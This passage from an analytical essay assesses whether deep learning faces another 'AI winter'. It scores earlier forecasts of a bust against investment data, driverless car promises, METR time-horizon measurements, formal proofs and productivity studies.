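These accounts are valuable, and the title finding supports them, but they need checking. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that insiders have written most histories of AI, usually from a narrowly American point of view. Even the standard periods come partly from a participant. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) dates the second wave of neural networks to the 1980s and 1990s and the start of the third to about 2006, based on a textbook that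 Bengio co-wrote.

People also exaggerate when they recall events. The vision specialist who described the unwelcome lunches recalled that when AlexNet was presented in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky seemed about 17 and his network had 100 million parameters. Krizhevsky was a graduate student, and the network had 60 million. The claim that nobody could publish is also an exaggeration. The journals founded during the boom continued to accept neural network papers, and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* kept that title until 2012, when it added "and Learning Systems". LeCun's long article on reading cheques appeared in a leading engineering journal in 1998. Even when papers were hard to place at the most fashionable conferences, they could be published elsewhere.

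The leading neural network researchers were also fairly comfortable while the field was out of favor. Hinton worked at Toronto, except from 1998 to 2001, when he set up and directed a computational neuroscience unit at University College London. LeCun worked for AT&T and later New York University, and Bengio had a group in Montreal. In 2009, three years before AlexNet, Microsoft invited Hinton to try neural networks on speech. He and two students matched the company's existing system within months, according to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Haigh quotes. Researchers who spent the same years on ideas that never worked have written few memoirs, so the available accounts make persistence look wiser than it usually is.

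The sceptics also had a reasonable case. The vision specialist recalled telling LeCun that a network with ten layers worked no better than its predecessor, and LeCun replying that there wasn't enough data. Both were right, because the data sets of the time were too small for the ten-layer network to do better.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays for long-term collaboration between scientists at different universities, was an important supporter of the group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. Cardon and colleagues call its support "exclusive", but that cannot be right, because the three had salaries from their universities or employers, Simard and colleagues did their work at Microsoft, and Schmidhuber's group was in Switzerland. In the United States, Paul Werbos, who had worked out a form of backpropagation in 1974, was a programme director at the National Science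 Foundation for more than 30 years. Mind Matters News' *Paul Werbos* (2021) credits him with steering much of the agency's funding for machine intelligence, but doesn't give how much went to neural networks.

CIFAR's programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, began only in 2004, so it cannot have sustained the group in the late 1990s. It did give a few scattered researchers a common purpose and a reason to meet regularly. Cardon and colleagues date the group's deliberate campaign to win back the machine learning community to 2005 to 2008. Hinton introduced the name "deep learning" in 2006, during that campaign.

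## How have earlier predictions of a repeat turned out?

Six years after AlexNet's victory, people who knew the history of AI began to predict another bust. Four of their warnings became well known. *Deep Learning* (2018), by the psychologist Gary Marcus, listed ten limits of the method. *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), a blog post by the computer vision researcher Filip Piekniewski, drew almost a quarter of a million views. In the journal editorial *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi said "I told you so" in advance. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, described four mistakes that lead people to expect too much. Mitchell had lived through the last winter. When she finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

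They predicted different things, which need separate scores.

| Warning | Technical progress | Money | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2018 | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | A "sharp downturn" is possible if driverless cars disappoint | May prove unsafe or never drive fully by themselves |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Larger networks no longer bring matching gains | A winter is "almost certain" at some point | Already failing |
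| Floridi, February 2020 | No specific claim | "A new AI winter is coming" | No specific claim |
| Mitchell, April 2021 | The path to human-level AI is unclear | Springs and winters are "likely to continue" | Late, because the problem is harder than people thought |

None of the four warnings included a date. Without one, a forecast of a winter can't be proved wrong, because the winter could still come later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids this problem by attaching dates to his forecasts, such as "by 2018" or "no earlier than 2021". He later colours them green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. We can only judge the four warnings by what has happened since.

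### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Marcus's main argument was that networks do well on cases close to their training examples and fail on others. He had tested this in 1997 with small networks that had to copy a binary number from input to output, with one unit for each digit. After training on even numbers only, the networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for example. A person would have seen at once that the task was to copy, but the networks had learned to leave the last output unit off, because every even number ends in 0 in binary.

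Newer networks had similar trouble. Marcus cited a test of 16 programs that answered questions about a short text. When the testers added one irrelevant sentence to each text, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent. He also thought some common-sense questions lay outside the scope of deep learning, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to use it to answer such questions.

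This was wrong as a forecast of a stall. Chatbots now answer the salad question easily, and the same kind of network writes software and solves hard mathematical problems. This progress doesn't settle whether networks still fail on unfamiliar cases. In Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs*, Marcus calls such failures the central point of his 2018 article and still considers them the most important weakness of language models.

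Piekniewski questioned whether a network 1,000 times as large as AlexNet was even 100 times as capable. He said image classifiers had stopped improving by the time they used about 100 times AlexNet's computing power. But they had little room left to improve on the test used in AlexNet's contest. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, many entrants had error rates of only 5 per cent by 2017, and the organisers ended the contest.

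He added that more computing power was of little use without far more data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply it. He was right about the need for data, but language models had another large supply in the ordinary text of the web. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that the performance of language models followed a power law as the models, their data and their computing power grew. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, as Marcus recounts in Fortune (2025). Under a power law, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction is 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase removes 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). A network 1,000 times as large would therefore not be 1,000 times as good, and falling short of that did not mean progress had stalled.

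Some of his other evidence was very weak. He noted that Andrew Ng, a prominent champion of deep learning, had posted only 0.26 messages a day on Twitter in early 2018, down from 0.67 in 2017. But Ng's rate had also dropped to 0.32 in 2015, before rising to its highest level the next year. In his October update, *AI winter* (2018), Piekniewski wrote that, when he last checked, no program had solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge in a general way. Three days later he added a note that OpenAI had done it.

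In March 2022 Marcus repeated his warning in an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT came out eight months later, and the title became a joke. Marcus (2026) replies that people misremember the essay. He had argued that making pure language models larger would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that developers would have to combine them with symbolic tools. He says the essay was not about revenue or the upper limits of AI. He counts coding agents such as Claude Code as proof, since they use code interpreters and other conventional software. But in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, written early in 2025, he conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work.

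He deserves some credit for this, because he recommended such combinations in 2018 and companies now sell them. However, he expected the symbolic part to do the reasoning while the network handled perception. In a coding agent, the network plans the work and writes the program, and the interpreter runs it. The comparison with the 1990s also depends on how researchers responded to the limits of their networks. Many switched to support vector machines in the 1990s, whereas after 2022 they kept the networks and gave them tools.

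### Did the money dry up?

*The prospect of an AI winter*, an essay from 2023, makes the funding forecasts testable by counting a downturn as an AI winter only if yearly worldwide investment in AI falls by at least half. No such fall has occurred since deep learning took off. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, quotes yearly totals for private investment from Stanford University's AI Index. They fell 28 per cent from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest one-year fall since 2013 was 22 per cent in 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology shares were falling.

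Floridi had in mind a milder winter, in which people temper their speculations, investors become more discerning and journalists move on to another subject. Investors did become more discerning in 2022, two years after his editorial, but ChatGPT then gave journalists more to write about than ever. He argued largely from the metaphor, writing that if AI has come through one winter, another must follow because seasons return. He also cited three articles from 2019 that asked whether a winter was coming, so his warning was based partly on earlier ones.

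People who denied that a winter was near did better. *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 article from Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, reported "little sign of impending winter" despite its title. The company was hardly neutral, since it earned money from interest in deep learning, but it was correct. In January 2020 the roboticist Noel Sharkey and others preferred the term "AI autumn", according to Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* (2020). In October 2021 IEEE Spectrum reported "scant evidence" of a fizzle, because companies were already earning more by using AI. The 28 per cent fall began within months, so even this forecast was only broadly right.

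The 2023 essay was a reply to William Eden, who had predicted a winter because AI was too unreliable, would not get much better and would earn too little. The essay put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5 per cent. Investment has more than tripled since then, so the evidence so far is against Eden. But the essay also predicted that ChatGPT and many similar products would be profitable within a year or two. In November 2026, Marcus wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that OpenAI and Anthropic had still never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic.

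In a smaller forecast, the essay's author suspected that companies building on other firms' models were overhyped, and named Character.AI, which had just raised over $200 million. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire its founders. What remained of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Huxiu. The author was right about the company, although some of its early investors probably did very well.

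Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial "dud". He now admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. After AI shares fell in autumn 2026, he wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped. Nerlich notes in *AI winter and AI bubble* (2025) that "bubble" can refer to either the technology or the market. Falling shares would support Marcus's warning about the market, but not his forecast that the technology would hit a wall.

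In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus also counts 16 of his own 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Several said that something would not happen, for example that AGI would not arrive. Forecasts like these are right in most years, so his score is little evidence of skill unless someone else does worse on the same questions. He then predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year the bubble peaked, although valuations might still rise before they fell. But by Huxiu's count, the companies developing the most advanced models raised $294.2 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, more than three times as much as in all of 2025.

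### Driverless cars

The sceptics were right about driverless cars. *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (Popular Science, 2018), *The long road to driverless cars* (infolaw, 2021) and the sceptics' website The NESS (2021) recorded some of the promises about the cars, and Brooks wrote about another in 2019.

| Who promised | What | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
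| Sergey Brin, Google | Driverless cars for consumers | 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, in 2015 | A fully autonomous car | 2018 | Missed |
| General Motors, in 2017 | Driverless taxis in several cities | 2019 | First paid rides in June 2022, in San Francisco |
| Elon Musk, in 2019 | A million cars that need no attention from the driver | 2020 | Missed |
| Ford, in 2016 | A car without steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Closed its self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
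| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, in 2016 | Fully autonomous cars everywhere | 2021 | Missed |

Mitchell attributes such misses to people underestimating how hard it is for a machine to see, walk and predict people's movements, because people do these things without conscious effort. The 2023 essay adds that driving combines many tasks, and a car has to be reliable at nearly all of them. If a journey includes 1,000 small decisions and a car gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will complete only 37 per cent of journeys without a mistake (0.999 to the power 1,000). To reach 99 per cent, it has to get each decision right 99.999 per cent of the time, with a hundredth of the errors, so it can look almost finished for many years.

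But the failure of driverless cars did not spread to the rest of AI. Marcus had warned that if the cars disappointed, all of AI might suffer a sharp fall in popularity and funding. Piekniewski went further and expected their failure to end the enthusiasm for deep learning. The cars did disappoint, and funding for driverless car companies fell 85 per cent, from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, according to Huxiu. Over the same two years, private investment in AI as a whole fell by only 28 per cent, and much of the remaining money went into language models.

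Drew McDermott had predicted the same chain of events in 1984, and he was roughly right. The mechanism has had two good tests, and it worked only in the first. A likely reason it did not work in the second is that by 2023 investors could move to another kind of AI, which used the same methods and many of the same engineers.

In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (2021), Piekniewski admitted that the collapse was taking longer than he had expected but remained "pretty convinced" that it would come. He also wrote that Waymo, Google's sister company, was in no position to expand beyond a few suburbs. He gave up on driverless cars too soon, although they did arrive later than Musk and Ford had expected. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several large American cities, and driverless car companies raised $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, more than in 2021.

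### Radiologists and other overdue forecasts

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton had assumed that reading images was most of the job, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out some procedures.

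Ng made a similar claim in late 2017 about a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays better than people did. By 2021 he had changed his view, as Piekniewski gleefully reported. Ng explained that a network could match radiologists on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, but do much worse on images from an older hospital nearby. Marcus had described this weakness, and in this case it delayed a product.

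Other forecasts are as hard to score as a prediction of an AI winter that gives no date. Mitchell quotes Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to beat people at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years. Neither statement includes a test, so supporters can point to what current systems do better than people, and critics can point to what they do worse.

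Huxiu's study tried to count such promises systematically. It collected 239 public predictions about AI that named a target year, the earliest from 1958, and reported that about 10 per cent had come true on time. The published results cover only 124 of these: 13 kept on time, 5 kept late, 17 kept in part and 89 not kept. The 13 kept on time are 10.5 per cent of those 124 but 5.4 per cent of all 239. The article does not account for the other 115, which may not be due yet.

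The result also depends heavily on one man and one product, since Musk alone made 78 of the 239 promises and 95 were about driverless cars. The article gives no rules for choosing promises or for deciding what counts as "in part". Journalists also tend to remember bold promises that failed, which makes those easier to find. The tally supports the modest conclusion that dated promises about AI have usually been late, but it can't be used to predict how late the next one will be.

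### The hype cycle

Many predictions of a repeat rely on the idea that new technologies follow a standard course. The best-known version is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It is a curve of expectations over time with five stages:

1. A breakthrough or demonstration attracts attention.
2. Publicity drives expectations to a peak that the technology cannot meet.
3. Products disappoint, and interest sinks into a "trough of disillusionment".
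4. Users slowly work out what the technology is good for.
5. It settles into ordinary use.

Neural networks seem to fit this curve well, with a peak around 1990, a trough around 2000 and wide use today. But almost any technology that was once fashionable can fit it, because the curve doesn't specify how to measure expectations or how long each stage lasts. A forecaster also needs to know where on the curve a technology is now, which can be hard to judge. In 2023 *The prospect of an AI winter* placed driverless cars in the fourth stage, steady improvement after disappointment, and doubted that investment in them had fallen much, but their funding was down by 85 per cent that year.

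Historical checks of the cycle have found that few technologies complete it. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that many technologies appeared once and then vanished, while only a handful moved through the stages in order. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. It also found that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. A technology at its peak may therefore avoid the trough, or fall in and stay there. Both checks depend on judgements about what counts as a peak or as wide use, but if technologies regularly followed the cycle, the pattern should have been clearer.

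### How many winters make a pattern?

The other general argument is that every AI boom so far has ended in a winter. This rests on three cases at most, and people disagree about which ones count. Mitchell counts two winters, one in the 1970s and one from the late 1980s. Huxiu counts only the second, when attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Thomas Haigh argues that there was no broad winter in the 1970s, noting that membership of the leading AI society in computing rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. The third case is the neural network bust of the 1990s, if it is counted separately.

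Three winters after three booms are limited evidence that another boom will end the same way. If each boom had only a 37 per cent chance of ending in a winter, all three would do so about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The count is also biased, since people are more likely to call a period of growth a "boom" if a bust followed it.

Predicting when a winter will come is harder still. AI has had two winters in its 70 years. If winters start at random and at a constant rate, this record suggests a chance of about 18 per cent that one will start in any given seven years. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95 per cent range for that chance runs from 2 to 51 per cent. The essay's estimate of 5 per cent by 2030 and a forecast of 50 per cent are both consistent with this history.

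The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because the winters had different causes. Official reports in Britain and the United States led to the cuts of the 1970s. For the winter of the 1980s, IEEE Spectrum blames specialised hardware that lost out to cheaper desktop computers, Mitchell blames programs that failed in unfamiliar situations, and Haigh stresses the cost of maintaining rules. In the 1990s, neural networks lost researchers to a rival method. Inflated promises preceded all three winters, but they were also made before 2021 and no winter followed, so they are a poor guide to when one will start.

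Individual areas of AI provide more cases. Huxiu sorted funding by theme, such as computer vision or AI in medicine. Of the 84 yearly totals it could compare with the year before, 14, or one in six, had fallen by more than half. If each year were independent, a theme would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one such fall in five years. These totals cover only companies in the study's database, and a few large deals can swing them. Still, they show that sharp falls within AI are common, and that the field as a whole avoided one because investors moved their money from one theme to another. That has been harder since 2024, because most of the money is now in a single theme, large models and the chips and applications that go with them.

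## Do today's systems fall short of their promises as those of the 1990s did?

In 1988 DARPA's panels found only four fielded systems among 77 neural network applications. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure is better evidence of usefulness than the first boom's sales of development kits, because people who give up on ChatGPT soon stop being counted.

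People are also giving these systems bigger jobs. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and editing files. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70 per cent of the people who used its agent Codex in May 2026 gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. That figure includes tasks whether or not Codex finished them. In a survey cited by Aiken (2026), 58 per cent of researchers worldwide used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, but only 22 per cent of the American researchers thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

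Richard Feynman's three questions for the DARPA panels, about uses, evidence and rival methods, also apply to today's systems. These systems now have many uses, from translation to programming, but the evidence is much stronger for some uses than for others.

### A theorem anyone can check

The clearest evidence in autumn 2026 came from mathematics. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s.

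It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table's rows are (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums with one term for every way of picking one number from each row and each column. The determinant subtracts half of the terms, while the permanent adds them all. For a 20 by 20 table, each sum has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant with fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the theorem shows that none exists, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

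Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A reader can therefore be sure of the theorem without trusting the company that sells the model. Buyers in 1988 had no comparable way to check Nestor's claim that its mortgage network was more consistent than human underwriters.

The proof is weaker evidence about everyday work, because a checker makes most failures harmless. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, Lean rejects the other 999 and the correct one still stands. When nobody can check the answers easily, one wrong answer in 100 may be too many. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case where checking came late. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, with formal versions of many of the proofs, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because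 of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on. In reinforcement learning, a program tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so developers need a quick way to tell which attempts succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Another measure, on which models worked without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had too little data to be sure. The recent rapid progress in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to progress in work that is harder to grade.

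### Twenty-seven hours or twelve minutes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to express a model's ability as a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed on half its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate the horizon, METR times people on many software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

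*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to seven hours by November 2026. It instead reached as much as 27 hours for public models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The researchers had to add harder tasks to measure this because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

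Two outsiders have checked the earlier figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early progress therefore looks greater than it was, but this cannot explain the growth since March 2025, because the horizon had already passed half an hour by then. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62.

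Language models' improving ability to predict text is another sign that progress has not stalled. Their error can be measured by log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The sample covers only one company's code, and better prediction doesn't translate directly into useful work. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger networks and better training have stopped producing gains.

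Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that need judgement too. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while designs by models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

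Agents look less capable in OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work than on METR's software tasks. The Rundown AI reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the gain may be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Results also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding for running finished models.

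Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. Naam looks at the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, because it is hard to delegate work to an agent that fails half the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

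The gap is real but probably much smaller than 133-fold. METR measured a horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent success. The horizon at 80 per cent must be shorter, so Naam's figure of 26.7 hours for that level looks too high. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratio falls to 33. At 50 per cent success, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's. Delegated tasks also include vague requests and some that nobody could complete. If a fifth of them were impossible, even a perfect agent could not get above 80 per cent, however short the tasks were.

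Still, 12 minutes is plausible. OpenAI's success rate rises by 11 percentage points when the task is half as long. If that continued for shorter tasks, agents would reach 80 per cent at about 20 minutes. An employee who can trust an agent only with jobs of that length has to divide up the work and check each piece.

### Right once and right every time

A few mistakes can spoil a system that is usually right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and at least three out of four people got it right. They also wrote three close variants of each question, with different names or a different layout. The final test has 136 groups of four,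 or 544 questions.

Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. They then calculated how often a model would get a question right in one try, how often it would succeed at least once in 16 tries (four at each of the four questions in a group), and how often it would succeed in all 16. The last measure is strict, because a model that answers a question correctly in five of the six tries has a one in three chance of being right in all four tries drawn from those six.

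| Model | Right in one try (%) | Right at least once in 16 (%) | Right all 16 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 100.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 100.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

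The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven points on one try but by 29 points on all 16 tries. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

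These numbers do not describe ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. They also do not show that people are more dependable. A single person got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, slightly less than Claude Opus 5.5 got on the whole test, and nobody asked people to answer 16 times. People's mistakes were often slips, such as leaving out a letter when copying the capitals from a sentence. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than four months after GPT-6 Astra and more than halved the share of groups in which at least one answer was wrong.

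The successful products of the 1990s, such as the Bell Labs cheque reader, passed doubtful cases to a person. A language model can do the same only if it signals when it is likely to be wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that, on the questions they failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39 per cent of the time, Google's 14 per cent and OpenAI's 7 per cent. The study did not count how often models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether these signals would help a user decide which answers to check.

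### The search for a rival

In the 1990s researchers left neural networks for support vector machines, which came from outside the field, but the main candidates to replace today's language models are neural networks. For long texts, the computation a transformer needs grows with the number of pairs of words, which is about a million for 1,000 words and 100 million for 10,000. State-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, avoid this growth by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, much as recurrent networks did. Diffusion language models produce a rough version of a whole passage and then refine it. Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta to start a company that develops "world models", networks that learn to predict how a situation will unfold.

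Researchers train all of these with backpropagation. If one of them replaced the transformer, a company that had bet on transformers might fail, but researchers would not have to abandon neural networks. Switching to systems that combine networks with rules or proof checkers would not require that either, because a network usually does the part that nobody knows how to program.

Neural networks still have strong rivals in narrower tasks, such as making predictions from tables of data. Banks keep credit records in this form, and credit scoring was one of the favourite applications of the 1990s boom. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared methods on 45 tabular data sets. Methods that combine many decision trees did better than deep learning on tables of about 10,000 rows. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues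 described TabPFN in *Nature*. This network, trained on millions of artificial tables, outperformed the tree-based methods on tables up to that size.

Claims for AI in science can also rest on weak comparisons, as they did in the 1990s. *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a physicist's article in Understanding AI, compares AI methods for solving equations with the best conventional ones and finds that AI's advantage usually disappears. It also describes DeepMind's 2023 announcement of 2.2 million new crystal structures, which materials scientists examined and found to be "mostly junk". These cases are reasons to check each application separately, but they do not suggest that conventional methods rival language models in language or software, where the main alternative is usually a person.

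### Do people get more done?

In early 2025 METR asked sixteen experienced developers to list 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR warned that the figures probably understated the time saved, because many developers had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tools had improved since the first trial, so the slowdown it found is no longer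 a good estimate of their effect. However, its finding that people misjudge how much time AI saves them still matters, because many other studies rely on people's own estimates.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Even if that is right, saving seven hours in a 40-hour week allows at most 21 per cent more work (40/33). Discovery may speed up by less than that. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. More good ideas are useful, but a laboratory that cannot run more experiments will not make discoveries much faster.

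The best-known figure on companies is much worse. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from an MIT project, made headlines by finding that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of more than 300 public projects. The report found that 60 per cent of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had put one into successful use. Critics objected to the small sample and the way the report measured success. The headline was also misleading about pilots, because a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded.

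General chatbots did better in the same report, with about 40 per cent of organisations putting them into use. Staff at more than 90 per cent of the companies used personal AI tools for work, often without an official subscription. Gains from that use would be hard to find in a company's accounts. The report is reasonable evidence that many early corporate projects disappointed, but not that 95 per cent were useless.

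AI companies should be in the best position to benefit, since they know the technology and have plenty of programming for it to do. METR looked for signs of this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, its main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But it had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot see it. DARPA's panels had a similar problem in 1988, when they relied on developers' accounts of their own networks, although METR did see the evidence itself.

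### When promises grow too

In 1988 Alfred Gschwendtner suggested that a neural network might serve as a radar operator's apprentice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal a year earlier and, by its own measurements, met it on time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The goal allowed for this help, but many people would expect an intern to need less.

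Today's systems do far more than those of the first boom, but their makers also promise more. OpenAI's next goal, for example, is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a buyer expects a system's ability, by whatever measure, to double every three months and it doubles every four, the buyer will be disappointed after a year because the system is eight times as capable instead of sixteen.

Forecasts have not always been too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests that the original forecast was about right, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Naam points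 to influential forecasts that went further, predicting that AI would complete tasks worth years of human work by 2027. That would require the horizon to grow more than a hundredfold from 27 hours.

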